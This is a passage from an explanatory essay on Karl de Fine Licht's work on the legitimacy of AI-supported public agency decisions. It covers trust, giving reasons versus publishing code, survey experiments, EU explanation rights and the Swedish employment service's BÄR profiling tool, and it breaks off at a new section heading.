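# Karl de Fine Licht on when algorithmic public decisions can be legitimate

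## What legitimacy means when a public agency uses AI

Karl de Fine Licht is a philosopher at Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg, Sweden. Much of his recent work is about public agencies that use artificial intelligence (AI) to make or prepare decisions about citizens, such as who gets a benefit, who gets help finding work, or whose tax return an inspector checks. He asks when such decisions are legitimate. By AI, he means machine learning and other methods of statistical prediction.

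His university page, Chalmers' *Karl de Fine Licht*, also lists papers on antibiotic resistance, solar parks and "hostile architecture", the design of public places to keep certain people away. His first paper on AI in government, written with Jenny de Fine Licht, came out in 2020 and argued that an agency does better to give the public reasons than to give it code. In 2021 he and Bengt Brülde, a philosopher at the University of Gothenburg, proposed definitions of trust and reliance. In 2024 he contributed to a study of trust in six Swedish agencies and, with Alexander Berman and Vanja Carlsson, examined BÄR, the Swedish Public Employment Service's statistical tool for sorting jobseekers by their distance from the job market. His 2025 papers cover how to choose between systems when values conflict and how to weigh a system's harm against its benefit. Most recently, in *AI Workslop*, de Fine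 Licht (2026) asked when it is wrong for a worker to pass on AI output that looks adequate but lacks substance.

### The right to decide and the public's acceptance

"Legitimacy" has two meanings that are easy to confuse. Normative legitimacy is the right to decide, whatever people think of the decision-maker. Perceived legitimacy is the public's view that a decision or decision-maker deserves acceptance. Engel (2026), in *Legitimacy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, makes a similar distinction between a prescriptive and a descriptive concept. Under the German constitutional law he describes, prescriptive legitimacy requires a statute authorizing any interference with freedom or property, and a chain of appointments linking the officials who carry it out to parliament.

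A public agency can be perceived as legitimate without having the right to make its decisions, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose a city starts using cameras and image recognition to fine litterers. No statute allows the fines, but the streets are cleaner and nearly everyone is pleased. The city has perceived legitimacy but no right to fine anybody. Now suppose a tax office uses software to pick returns for audit, under a valid statute and through properly appointed staff. The office has the right to decide, but half the town doesn't accept this because they believe a false rumour that the software targets shopkeepers.

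The 2020 paper is mostly about perceived legitimacy, on the grounds that a state whose citizens do not accept its decisions has to force them to comply. Such coercion is costly and inefficient, and also normatively suspect in a democracy. This argument has a limit, because an agency that won acceptance by deceiving people would save the cost of coercion but remain just as suspect.

### Trust, reliance and how they go wrong

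Acceptance often depends on trust, which de Fine Licht and Brülde (2021) try to define in *On Defining "Reliance" and "Trust"*. They begin with reliance. A relies on B for some outcome C when A judges that B makes C more likely. B can be an object, such as a climbing rope. If B is an agent, A believes that B is able and motivated to bring C about and has a reasonable opportunity to do so.

Trust is reliance based on a moral belief. A trusts B to do C when A relies on B because A thinks that B sees itself as morally obliged to do C, or as responsible for caring about it. A passenger can trust a cab driver who dislikes him, so long as he thinks she feels responsible for getting him to his destination. The definition also helps explain why a climber whose rope snaps is disappointed in the rope, while a passenger whose driver abandons him blames her. People who trust someone usually also think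 that the person really has that responsibility.

De Fine Licht and Brülde allow the trusted party, B, to be a government or an agency. Anyone who doubts that collectives are agents can say that we trust only their representatives. The definition also distinguishes trust from reliance, which talk of "trust in AI" tends to merge. A jobseeker can rely on an agency's statistical prediction tool much as a climber relies on a rope, but the tool does not regard itself as responsible for anything, so the jobseeker can trust only the agency or its staff in this sense.

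Such trust can be misplaced, because every condition in the definition concerns what A believes about B, and A may be wrong. The agency may be less competent than it looks. Its caseworkers may have no time to do what the citizen is counting on them to do, or may think the software supplier is responsible. De Fine Licht and Brülde accept that more trust is not always better, and they leave for later work the question of when trust is justified.

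Surveys are of limited help in spotting the problem. In *Exploring the measurement of political trust*, Rydén, de Fine Licht and colleagues (2024) used Swedish survey data (n = 1,760), in which the same questions were repeated for six public agencies, to model how answers to the usual trust question varied with what people thought of each agency. The answers reflected perceived competence more than perceived motivation. By the 2021 definitions, the usual question therefore measures something closer to reliance. An agency with a high score can infer that people think it is competent, but it can infer less about whether they think it feels responsible towards them.

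### Should the system advise or decide?

A system is opaque when the people who use it or are affected by it cannot follow how it gets from data to a result. A model that adds up the votes of several hundred decision trees is opaque to a caseworker even if the caseworker can inspect every tree. Accountability means that an identifiable person or body must answer for a decision, and that others can make them correct it. An agency can be accountable for an opaque system if somebody takes responsibility for its results and has the power to overturn them. But this is harder, because an official who cannot follow how the system reached a result has little basis for assessing a citizen's objection to it.

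An agency must first choose whether AI will advise an official who formally makes the decision (decision support) or decide alone (automated decision). The 2020 paper treats decision support as the more plausible use, but an official can formally make a decision without reviewing it. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), a survey experiment in which respondents read differing descriptions of public services, includes a welfare office that officially uses AI only for decision support. Every decision needs a supervisor's approval, but staff cuts have left the remaining officers with no time to review most of what they approve, and a citizen who objects gets a human reconsideration only after another round of AI review. Another description includes a system whose criteria even the welfare administration does not know. The survey reports that gains in efficiency raised respondents'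 trust but lowered their sense of control, and that both fell when the descriptions brought out risks of this kind.

Researchers who study the choice usually divide perceived legitimacy into three parts, following work by the political scientists Fritz Scharpf and Vivien Schmidt on the European Union. Input legitimacy is about who has a say, throughput legitimacy is about how the process runs, and output legitimacy is about how good the results are.

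The parts of legitimacy are not entirely separate. In a laboratory experiment described by Engel, participants earned money through tedious work and owed 30 percent of it as tax, which went to organisations on a list of ten. They could pay for a say in which ones received it. The bigger the say, the more they would pay for it and the more faithfully they paid the tax. Most of them also believed, correctly, that other people would vote for recipients they themselves found acceptable. Engel concludes that they wanted a say, which is a form of input legitimacy, as a means to the result.

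### What happens when AI joins the decision

Starke and Lünich (2020), in *Artificial intelligence for political decision-making in the European Union*, tested three ways of setting the EU's annual budget on 572 members of a German volunteer panel in April 2019. Everyone read a text of about 250 words on how the EU sets its budget and saw the same pie chart of spending. In one version politicians made the budget (182 respondents), in another an AI system did (204), and in a third the system proposed a budget that politicians debated and passed (186). The table below shows the average ratings on scales from 1 to 5. Its last two rows are both measures of output legitimacy.

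| | Politicians alone | AI proposes, politicians decide | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input legitimacy | 1.90 | 1.66 | 1.45 |
| Throughput legitimacy | 2.92 | 2.84 | 2.55 |
| Will reach its goals | 3.37 | 3.31 | 3.18 |
| Acceptance of the decision | 3.15 | 3.12 | 2.67 |

All three arrangements differed significantly on input, though even the politicians scored badly. Politicians with AI advice did as well as politicians alone on throughput and acceptance, and AI alone did worse than both. On reaching goals, the only significant gap was between AI alone and politicians alone. The effects are modest, but the budget was identical in every version, so respondents who accepted it less when AI had made it were reacting to the procedure.

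In the "AI alone" version, the European Court of Auditors checks the machine's budget, and the president of the European Commission and the budget commissioner then sign it, so humans still formally approve it. The mixed version added debate and negotiation, with the power to change the proposal. If that is what respondents valued, a signature at the end adds very little legitimacy, and decision support has to mean that the official can decide otherwise and sometimes does. The experiment cannot show whether it is, because the mixed version also brought the elected parliament back in.

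Starke and Lünich point out that their panel was better educated than the German population and that nobody is about to let a machine set the EU budget. I would add that, for agencies, setting that budget is very different from deciding one person's claim for sickness benefit.

British respondents held similar views in three studies reported in *How do citizens perceive the use of Artificial Intelligence in public sector decisions?* (Haesevoets, Verschuere and Van Severen, 2024), which recruited people from the online panel Prolific. Respondents wanted AI to carry considerably less weight than politicians, citizens or human experts, and preferred it to advise these groups. They thought that AI, like experts, contributes more to good results than to participation or procedure. They also found it more suitable for decisions with little ideological charge. But ideological charge is a poor guide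 for an agency deciding about individuals, since refusing someone a benefit can ruin them even when the decision is not ideologically contentious.

Lünich and Starke have since returned to the question with a larger sample and a more realistic case, in *With AI through the energy crisis* (Lünich, Roth and Starke, 2026). They asked 1,205 Germans, with quotas for age, gender and education, about choosing sites for wind turbines. In one version, an AI system proposed the sites using data that included local acceptance. In the other, a citizens' council selected them. A regional authority gave final approval in both. Half the respondents also read a statement by the economics minister, Robert Habeck, describing energy as a weapon, but the statement made no detectable difference.

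The version without AI scored 0.23 points higher on input legitimacy, on a five-point scale. The gaps on throughput, goals and approval of the decision were 0.06 points or less, and none was statistically significant. The study could have missed a small difference on these three measures, but the 95 percent confidence intervals extend to an advantage of at most about 0.17 points for the version without AI.

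Even the input gap may have little to do with AI. Citizens' councils are not a routine part of German planning, so Lünich and colleagues compared AI with an unusually participatory alternative. They also had no version in which AI decided alone. Respondents saw only a small difference in how large a part technical applications played, rating it 3.6 out of 5 for the AI version and 3.2 for the citizens' council. They answered in July and August 2022, a few months before ChatGPT was released.

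Respondents who already trusted politicians and AI gave higher ratings throughout. Similarly, *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, describes a study in which general information about ethical AI did little for citizens' trust, and their existing trust in government or AI was a better predictor. *Exploring citizens' stances on AI in public services* reports interviews with 20 people in Norway who were shown a prototype welfare service. They were generally positive, which the paper attributes partly to high trust in government and partly to the presence of humans in the process. If people judge a system largely by what they already think of the government, their judgement is poor evidence of the system's quality, and a trusted agency could introduce a bad system with little protest.

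Finnish experiments are closer to the decisions that agencies make about individuals. *Algorithmic governance* (2025) compares how 842 top-level public administrators and a representative sample of 3,245 citizens view the use of algorithms in child protection. Transparency and human discretion both raised perceived legitimacy, more so among the administrators. Officials may therefore overestimate how much these safeguards increase legitimacy in the eyes of citizens.

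All these studies measure acceptance, which can rise without any change in who has the right to decide. In Fulay's *AI and Collective Decisions* (2026), an AI interviewer collected people's experiences of policy issues, and an interactive display showed those experiences beside the predicted support for each policy. Using the display raised perceived legitimacy and trust in a randomised experiment with 181 participants, all of whom faced decisions that went against their stated preferences. That is useful to a public body that wants the losing side to accept the outcome, but the display did not change who had decided or on what authority. Survey results cannot settle whether an agency may let AI advise or decide, which depends on its statutes, on who holds office and on who must answer for mistakes.

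## What to tell the public: reasons or code

An agency with statutory authority and an official in charge still has to choose what to tell the people it makes decisions about. An agency that uses a system to rank benefit claims, for example, could publish the source code, the training data and the minutes of the meetings at which officials settled the system's goals. Or it could withhold these and give each claimant a short explanation and the name of someone accountable for the decision. In their 2020 paper, Karl and Jenny de Fine Licht recommend the short explanation as a default for agencies that want to be perceived as legitimate.

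### What an agency would disclose

They borrow a scene from the British comedy show *Little Britain*, in which an official types a claimant's details into her computer and announces, "Computer says no." This is funny because we expect officials to give us reasons that we could accept. The scene would be even more absurd if she hid nothing and showed the claimant the hundreds of decision trees behind the answer.

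The claimant lacks transparency in rationale, which means telling the public the reasons for a decision and who is responsible for it. Turning the screen round is a step towards transparency in process, which means opening up the deliberations, data and code behind the decision. The two differ only in degree, since it is hard to describe a process without revealing some of the reasons. The de Fine Lichts use "full transparency" to mean both together.

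They divide the making of an AI-supported decision into three phases. In goal-setting, decision-makers choose what the system should aim at, what data it may use and how to weigh conflicting goals. For example, a city that wants AI to pick buildings for renovation has to decide how to weigh the time since the last renovation against cost-effectiveness. That is a political choice, and programmers need it stated more exactly than politicians usually state it. In coding, developers choose and clean the data, test the system, and decide how accurate it must be and whether its accuracy may differ between groups. In implementation, officials use the results, or the system decides alone. Those involved then return to the earlier phases as they learn from experience, for example when a working system turns out to discriminate.

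| Phase | Transparency in rationale | Transparency in process |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-setting | The goals, their priorities and the case for them | The decision-makers' deliberations |
| Coding | Why the developers chose these data and methods | The programmers' deliberations, the training data and the test data |
| Implementation | The reason for the individual decision, who answers for it and where to appeal | The source code and records of how officials use the system |

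Their example from the implementation phase is a bank customer who asks for a loan. The AI assistant tells her that a loan of size X requires collateral Y, because Z percent of people with less than Y have defaulted. She has Y minus 100, so she doesn't get the loan. If she thinks this is unfair, she can argue her case to the clerk, who starts an appeal. She knows what counted against her, how far short she fell and how to appeal, without learning anything about the code.

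The bank example is convenient because its rule is a threshold on a single quantity, which anyone could state in a sentence. A system that weighs sixty variables together may have no such threshold, and a sentence that cites only one variable would be a simplification at best.

### Four arguments for opening everything

Officials who know that the public is watching may work harder for the public and less for themselves, but the de Fine Lichts argue that an audience also makes deliberation worse. Officials find it hard to change their minds in public or to ask questions that sound stupid, and they have many such questions about AI. They may start avoiding blame instead of looking for the best solution, and take too long to repair a system that is doing damage quickly. The code would have to be much simpler before the public could understand it, which would make the system easier to game and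 give industry less reason to innovate.

The point about deliberation is the better one. Publishing the code could make programmers more careful even if only a dozen outsiders read it. People can also game the system when they are given reasons. The bank customer, for example, now knows that she needs to find another 100 from somewhere.

Openness might also help people understand decisions, and so make them more confident in the people who make them. The de Fine Lichts reply that full transparency gives people too much information. Someone who receives the minutes, the data and the code has to search for the one relevant fact, and most people won't try, so a short justification serves them better. This is surely true, but full transparency includes the short justification, so people could read it and ignore the rest. Information overload shows that the code adds little for most readers. To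 show that an agency should withhold the code, the de Fine Lichts need the claim that publishing it does harm.

They make that claim in reply to the argument from control, which holds that the public is like an employer who cannot see what the staff are doing, and that openness lets it correct or dismiss them. But a suspicious public may think that the published code is not the code in use, or that it contains a back door. People who read the code and don't understand it may feel less in control than before, and may no longer know whom to blame for what. Reasons with a name attached let people respond when a problem is raised, as a fire brigade responds to alarms, while full openness would require them to patrol for problems like the police.

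The remaining argument is that people find openness fair in itself, even when they can't follow what they see. The de Fine Lichts answer that, according to research, transparency does not reliably increase trust and sometimes reduces it. Real decision-making involves a lot of muddling through, and people who watch it are disappointed. Giving reasons, by contrast, signals respect and may help people accept decisions that go against them. Some of the evidence comes from vignette experiments on decisions in schools by Jenny de Fine Licht, Naurin and colleagues. In these experiments, carefully justifying a decision after a closed meeting could make people more accepting of the procedure, and opening the meeting worked better only when the participants came close to an ideal of democratic deliberation.

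An agency should be uneasy about using this last reply. If its process is bad, the public is right to be disappointed, and keeping the process closed preserves undeserved acceptance. The de Fine Lichts agree that the remedy is to improve the process, but doubt that any real process would satisfy everyone.

Although their proposal is to give the public reasons rather than code, they accept access for auditors, researchers and others who can make sense of an algorithm, and they see good reasons to let the decision-makers themselves examine it. They also require that somebody identifiable be responsible and that the citizen be able to appeal. They admit that the analysis rests on many "assumptions and guesses".

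### Reasons invented afterwards

An agency that has to publish only its reasons can decide on one ground and announce another. Economists call this window-dressing, and the obvious way to detect it is to look at the decision process, which the proposal keeps from the public. The de Fine Lichts reply by citing the political scientist Daniel Naurin, who found that European Union lobbyists still had to "get dressed for politics" behind closed doors and present serious, well-reasoned positions. If even lobbyists do this, the gap between public and private argument may be smaller than people imagine. The de Fine Lichts add that officials think harder before they act when they know they will have to explain themselves.

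The reply has some force for goal-setting and coding, since people do this work and have to persuade colleagues. But even there it doesn't prove enough, because a lobbyist can give the same respectable argument in private and in public without being motivated by it.

It doesn't carry over to a statistical model, which isn't under social pressure to offer reasons that others would take seriously, as Naurin's lobbyists were. Often a separate method produces the explanation after the model has produced its result, and nothing guarantees that the stated factor determined that result. Explanations may also be unstable, as BÄR's turned out to be. Suppose a letter tells a claimant that the system flagged her because of gaps in her income records, when the main factor was her postcode. Nobody has lied to her, and the official who signed the letter may believe it, but she will spend her appeal arguing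 about her income records instead of her postcode.

Someone could check this by changing the postcode, leaving the income records alone and running the system again. That takes access to the system, so the access that the de Fine Lichts allow auditors has to be required wherever a model supplies the reasons. Officials can't be relied on to check for themselves. In a lending experiment reported in Chan's *Preference for Explainable AI* (2026), participants used an AI's predictions of default. They were more likely to override its profit-maximising advice when explanations revealed that it penalised non-White or female borrowers. But when their own bonuses depended on repayment, they asked for the predictions and avoided the explanations.

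### Experiments on explanations

In *Explaining Why the Computer Says No* (2023), Stephan Grimmelikhuijsen ran an early test of whether explaining an algorithmic decision or making the algorithm accessible does more for public trust. One scenario was a denied visa, where officials have little discretion, and the other was a suspicion of welfare fraud, where they have a lot. Explanation did more for trust than access, and some of the gain extended to the human decision-maker, but the effects were not robust across the two scenarios. Fang, Zhou and Chen repeated the test in China in *A Replication of Explaining Why the Computer Says No* (2025). Explanations again raised trust, with larger effects where discretion was high. But access mattered too, which counts against the view that opening the code has no effect on public trust or lowers it.

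Some research also supports naming a responsible person. In two survey experiments, Li and Sun (2025), in *Is Algorithmic Accessibility Sufficient?*, found that accountability influenced trust in both algorithms and officials more than access did. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *When artificial intelligence meets accountability*, varied who gives an account of an AI-supported decision and who receives it. Respondents thought it more legitimate for a human to give the account than for the AI system to do so, and they preferred the officials who operate the system to the developers who built it.

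Henning and Langenbach (2024) ran the most detailed test of different kinds of reason in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*. They showed 4,250 people in Germany three cases: an asylum seeker who wants to move from Cologne to Hamburg to be near his sister, a mother looking for a bilingual daycare place, and a student applying for a master's programme. In each case, respondents read a letter from the authority that either had a human signature or said the decision was fully automated.

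The letters also differed in the reasons they gave. In the daycare case, one version refused the place without giving a reason. Another added that the authority had followed the applicable regulations, which doesn't explain the refusal. A third stated the general rule that allocation depends on the capacity of the chosen centres. The two fullest versions applied this rule to the mother's case. The causal version said that her chosen centres had no free places, and the counterfactual version said that she could have had an offer if she had considered centres further away. The table shows the rise in perceived fairness compared with a letter that gave no reasons, on a seven-point scale and across all three cases.

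| Reason in the letter | Human decision | Automated decision |
|---|---|---|
| "Applicable regulations" only | +0.39 | +0.30 |
| General rule | +0.34 | +0.48 |
| Counterfactual reason | +0.74 | +1.10 |
| Causal reason | +0.82 | +1.22 |

Individual reasons raised perceived fairness the most, and they raised it more for automated decisions than for human ones. Without them, people rated human decisions at least 0.47 points fairer than automated ones. The gap shrank to 0.17 with a causal reason and to 0.21 with a counterfactual one. This supports the 2020 proposal, since the reasons that worked best closely resemble the bank's explanation to its customer.

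The top row is less comforting, because a sentence with no content made decisions seem fairer. In the university case, when a human decided, it raised perceived fairness as much as an individual reason did. The researchers also wrote all the reasons themselves and didn't connect them to a working system, so the ratings would have been the same if every reason had been false. An agency that tracked only its fairness scores would have no cause to check whether the reasons it gave were true.

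*Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems* (2025) reports similar results from two experiments with Dutch respondents, using a mock version of a system that the Dutch police use to advise citizens. In the first (n = 717), explaining the procedure, the rationale or both raised trust and made people more likely to follow the recommendation. The second (n = 1,005) added instructions for getting the outcome the person wanted. An earlier abstract, *Trust in algorithmic recommendations* (2021), calls the effect "limited but real". People may be responding to the government's effort to explain, whatever the explanation contains.

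Explanations can also have small effects. Boulu-Reshef and Louafi (2026), in *Explaining Algorithms*, asked representative samples in France, Germany and Italy about six systems, and added a non-technical explanation of how the system works to some of the descriptions. The explanations made people modestly more willing to delegate decisions, mainly by making them feel better about the systems and less by changing their beliefs. Worries about privacy persisted. A French robo-adviser, an automated investment service, showed some of its real clients, chosen at random, graphical explanations of their risk scores, but the expected increase in how closely they followed its advice did not appear.

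There is fair evidence that giving reasons raises acceptance, at least in surveys, but much less evidence that opening the process lowers it. The tests of access concern algorithms, not the meetings where officials choose a system's goals. The nearest evidence on those meetings is still the school experiments, which did not involve AI.

### Reasons as something citizens are owed

Beckman, Hultin Rosenberg and Jebari ask a different question, namely when a public authority that uses machine learning has democratic legitimacy, a form of normative legitimacy. Their account draws on the political philosopher Thomas Christiano, who holds that people have an interest in being treated as equals and in being able to see that they are. People disagree about justice, make mistakes and misread each other's interests, so they can't just take an official's word that they are being treated as equals.

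Agencies and courts get their authority largely from carrying out what the legislature has decided. To check that they do, citizens need reasons that connect the law to the facts of the case, and those reasons must be accessible to the people affected and to relevant third parties. Beckman and his colleagues call this requirement the principle of publicity. It doesn't require an agency to disclose everything, and they accept secrecy in some cases, such as trials of children.

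Machine learning causes trouble on both counts. The police may fine a driver because they measured her speed, but not because she drives a sports car and drivers of sports cars tend to speed. Decisions based on a model rest on the second kind of reason, because the model sorts people by their resemblance to others. These reasons are also hard to discover, because the model stores what it has learned as numerical weights that nobody can read, researchers don't fully understand why the methods work, and suppliers may keep the details secret.

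The customer who was refused a loan has never defaulted, but she is told that she was refused because other people with too little collateral did. If a public agency gave her that reason, the de Fine Lichts could count it as a good explanation, while Beckman and his colleagues would object to it. A statute that set the collateral requirement would remove their objection, because "you have less than the law requires" is a reason about her.

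Their practical conclusion is less demanding than the principle suggests. Nobody expects a police officer to explain how she matched a driver's face to a licence, so a camera that does the same job needs no further justification. Even a model that replaces a step officials used to explain can be legitimate if the institutions around it are public and give reasons. The decision to introduce the model must be open and reasoned, and the bodies that hear appeals must not use machine learning. Allowing such a model is in tension with their earlier demand that the reasons behind the decisions themselves be accessible.

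The de Fine Lichts can reply that they were writing about perceived legitimacy, and that they left open which reasons a democracy ought to accept as public justification. They can add that they too want public reasons for a system's goals, somebody who answers for it and a route of appeal. This is a fair defence, but it limits what an agency may take from the paper. A letter that cites "applicable regulations" can raise perceived fairness and still fail the principle of publicity completely. (Karl de Fine Licht's 2025 procedure for choosing between systems includes a publicity condition of its own.)

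### Explanations that people can use

A true and accessible reason may still be useless to the person who gets it. Murray-Rust, Alfrink and Zaga (2025), in *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems*, argue that transparency is meaningful when it connects to people's lived experience, is technically feasible and lets people act on it. Acting on it can mean contesting a decision or working out that one belongs to a group the system treats badly.

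Individual explanations are poor at revealing patterns across decisions. A hundred rejected claimants could each receive an accurate letter about their own income records, and none would learn that the system rejects people from their district twice as often as people from elsewhere. Finding that out requires data on many decisions. The 2020 proposal gives researchers such data, but Murray-Rust and colleagues want the people affected to be able to influence how an agency commissions and uses a system. That brings back some transparency in process, for a purpose that the overload argument doesn't address. Tenants' associations and newspapers can also interpret information that would be too much for a single claimant.

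### The right to an explanation in EU law

European law already gives people part of this. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), a mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing ten euros a month because an automated credit assessment found her insufficiently creditworthy. The General Data Protection Regulation entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. The EU Court of Justice ruled on 27 February 2025 that this means an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data.

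The Court held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. It might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have led to a different result, which is the kind of counterfactual reason given in the daycare letter. If the company claims that the information contains trade secrets, it must give the information to the supervisory authority or the court, which then weighs the interests on each side. The de Fine Lichts propose a similar division, with reasons for the citizen and closer inspection by those equipped to do it. But the explanation must cover what was "actually applied", so a plausible reason that played no part in the result would not qualify, even if it satisfied the customer.

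Article 86 of the EU AI Act reaches further into government because it also applies when an official decides with a system's advice. The right in the data protection regulation concerns decisions based solely on automated processing. Article 86 covers adverse decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that rest on the output of most of the high-risk systems the Act lists, including those that assess eligibility for essential public benefits. The person affected can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The article does not apply where other EU law already provides the same right, and the law can make exceptions.

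Under the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the sections that define high-risk systems and set the requirements for them, until December 2027 at the latest for the listed systems. Article 86 is not in those sections but depends on their definition. If they were postponed, a claimant could invoke the right once Article 86 applies, and the agency could reply that no system yet counts as high-risk.

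## Choosing a system when accuracy, explanation and legality conflict

The most accurate system available to an agency may be the hardest to explain, and the law may require reasons that the agency can give only if it uses a less accurate one. In *Resolving value conflicts in public AI governance*, de Fine Licht (2025) proposes a procedure for such choices and applies it to BÄR. The agency identifies the conflict, eliminates systems that are clearly worse than others, and has the people concerned deliberate and vote on the rest.

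### Identifying the conflict

Agencies check AI systems against trustworthy-AI criteria such as accuracy, explainability, fairness, legality and the possibility of appeal. Some of these are derivative values, which matter because they serve a more basic one. For example, agencies want calibration because it leads to better decisions. When a calibrated system gives people a 70 percent chance of finding work, about seven in ten of them do. Fundamental values, such as legality, are those that a democratic state must uphold and that do not reduce to other values. For Swedish agencies, de Fine Licht takes the fundamental values from an official guide to good administration: democracy, legality, objectivity, free formation of opinion, respect, and efficiency and service.

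De Fine Licht asks the agency to define its terms first, because some conflicts disappear once it does. If derivative values still conflict, the agency can ask which system better serves the values behind them. If fundamental values conflict, it may have nothing further to appeal to. Two systems may then be incommensurable, meaning it is not determinately true that either is better or that they are equally good.

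The distinction is hard to maintain in practice. Accuracy is derivative, but it serves efficiency, which is on the official list, and explainability serves legality. In de Fine Licht's analysis of BÄR, a single disagreement about which model to use therefore appears both as accuracy against explainability and as efficiency against legality. For the agency, the more important question is whether the elimination rules leave it with more than one system.

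### Eliminating inferior systems

There are three such rules. Dominance rules out a system that is worse than another in at least one respect and better in none. Under supervaluationism, which comes from the philosophy of vagueness, the agency considers every reasonable way of making a vague term such as "fairness" precise, and rules out a system that does worse on all of them. Maximality, from the economist Amartya Sen, rules out any system that is determinately worse than at least one alternative. The agency may then choose any remaining system without showing that it is the best.

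Some invented scores show how the rules work together. Suppose that reasonable people disagree about how to weigh accuracy against explainability, and would give accuracy anywhere from 30 to 70 percent of the weight.

| System | Accuracy | Explainability | Total if accuracy counts 30% | Total if accuracy counts 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 40 | 52 | 68 |
| B | 60 | 70 | 67 | 63 |
| C | 55 | 65 | 62 | 58 |
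| D | 85 | 10 | 32.5 | 62.5 |

B dominates C, which rules C out. No system dominates D, the most accurate, but A has a higher total than D at every weight in the range. If each weight is one way of making "better overall" precise, then D is determinately worse than A under supervaluationism, and so is ruled out under maximality. A and B both remain, because A has the higher total at a weight of 70 percent and B has the higher total at 30 percent.

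System D is ruled out only because everyone accepts the range of weights. Someone who could reasonably give accuracy 95 percent of the weight would prefer D to A. De Fine Licht is less careful about this in his own illustrations. For example, he says an agency can exclude a system that is consistently harder to explain than another, but this is true only if the system has no advantage on another criterion.

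### How BÄR worked

In 2019, the Swedish government decided that the employment service should develop a statistical tool to make its assessments more consistent and accurate. The service launched the tool, BÄR, in 2020 to help decide who gets a place in Prepare and Match, a programme in which private providers train and guide jobseekers. *Too Far Away from the Job Market*, a study of the letters that explain these decisions, describes the original version. A neural network, trained on 1.1 million profiles of past jobseekers, estimated each person's chance of having a job within six months. It used 26 variables, such as age and education, and data about the person's postal area. The tool combined this estimate with how long the person had been unemployed, and classed them as too near to the job market for the programme, suitable for it, or too far away. The thresholds between these groups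 were a political or administrative choice that depended partly on available resources.

Caseworkers formally made the decision, but the agency told them to follow the software's recommendation in most cases and not to edit the reasons the software wrote for the jobseeker's letter. These reasons listed the main factors but didn't show how each had affected the recommendation. Length of unemployment always came first, even though its importance varied from case to case. The software ranked the other factors with LIME, a method that uses a simpler model to approximate a complex one around a single prediction. LIME could produce different explanations for the same prediction.

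Berman, de Fine Licht and Carlsson (2024), in *Trustworthy AI in the public sector*, found that the agency's management lacked a thorough technical understanding of the system. A caseworker who could not explain a decision would therefore have had trouble getting an explanation from a manager. They also found that pressure to be efficient often overshadowed ethical questions and the involvement of those affected. They recommended including jobseekers in the decision-making and teaching both managers and staff more about AI.

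### The model that beats the network

The agency also tested alternatives to the network. De Fine Licht gives these accuracies:

| System | Accuracy | Ease of explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Random baseline | 57% | Not applicable |
| Linear model | 66% | High |
| Neural network | 68% | Low |
| Decision tree with six linear models | 74% | Fairly high |

De Fine Licht first compares the network with the simple linear model. Neither dominates the other, since the network is more accurate and the linear model is easier to explain. He suggests that the linear model might be the better choice under maximality, because it does better on legality and democracy and the network's two extra points of accuracy are not enough to compensate. He adds that this is not clear-cut.

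But "not enough to compensate" is a judgement about how much accuracy a better explanation is worth, and if the values are incommensurable, it's doubtful that anyone can make that judgement determinately. De Fine Licht could reply that incommensurable values still allow some verdicts, such as that a tiny gain in accuracy would not justify a complete loss of explanation, whatever the exact weights. This is plausible, but he also argues that two percentage points may be substantial, because the agency makes hundreds of thousands of decisions a year. With 200,000 decisions, two points would mean 4,000 more correct forecasts. If a reasonable person could prefer those forecasts to better explanations, the network is not determinately worse, and neither system is ruled out.

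The fourth model makes this argument unnecessary. It is six points more accurate than the network and also easier to explain, so it dominates the network if the figures are comparable. De Fine Licht introduces this model only after he has applied the elimination rules, under the heading of technical optimisation, and does not apply them again. He even asks his proposed committee to decide between the network's slightly higher accuracy and a model that is easier to explain. Later he says that his procedure might have favoured the 74 percent model, but that this would depend on deliberation, not on a ranking of values fixed in advance. But rejecting the network requires no such ranking, because someone who cares only about accuracy and someone who cares only about explanation would both reject it. The agency would still have to choose between the two interpretable models, but that choice is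 much easier because one is eight points more accurate and only a little more complex.

The figures may not be comparable, because De Fine Licht does not say whether the agency tested every model on the same people and the same outcome. He also says caseworkers predict long-term unemployment with 10 percent accuracy. That can't be the same measure, since anyone who got a yes-or-no question wrong nine times out of ten could be right nine times out of ten by predicting the opposite. Dominance also has to hold for every value that matters. If the 74 percent model made more mistakes about disabled jobseekers than the network did, for instance, the network could still be the better choice.

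Slides by an analyst at the agency support the 68 percent figure. Helgesson (2024), in *SPES's Job Seeker Profiling*, gives the same accuracy for the model used from 2020 to 2023, but warns that accuracy depends heavily on how common each outcome is. In his test of a newer model, 29 percent of jobseekers found a job and 71 percent didn't. The model was right 76 percent of the time. Random guesses in the same proportions would be right 59 percent of the time (0.29² + 0.71²), but always predicting "no job" would be right 71 percent of the time. If the 57 percent baseline for the older models was also based on random guesses, always predicting the more common outcome would have been about 69 percent accurate, slightly better than the neural network. An agency that follows de Fine Licht's advice to define its terms should therefore define "accuracy" first.

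### What replaced the network

The 2025 paper describes BÄR's neural network in the present tense, but the Swedish employment service had replaced it two years earlier. The service reported to the government that several reviews had found room for improvement and that it had introduced a new model in April 2023 (Arbetsförmedlingen 2023). The new model is a survival model, which follows people over time and estimates their chances of finding work without labour-market programmes. Helgesson puts its accuracy at 74.9 percent on what appears to be the same task on which the neural network scored 68 percent.

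The tool is still in use. The Swedish Public Employment Service's *How we assess your suitability for Prepare and match* now describes the tool's recommendation as one part of the caseworker's overall assessment. The caseworker makes the final decision, but the tool alone determines which of three payment levels the provider receives. The programme also continues, and the agency's *Ökad kostnadseffektivitet i matchningstjänsterna* set out further changes to it for 2026.

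The agency thus found a more accurate model without the deliberative procedure that de Fine Licht recommends. Swiss research also suggests that the conflict between accuracy and explanation is often mild in this field. *Transparent and Fair Profiling in Employment Services* (2025) found that making a profiling model sparser and smoother, so that it was easier to understand, only slightly reduced its performance. An agency should seriously try to build a simple model that is good enough before it convenes anyone to discuss a trade-off.

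### A directive to use AI

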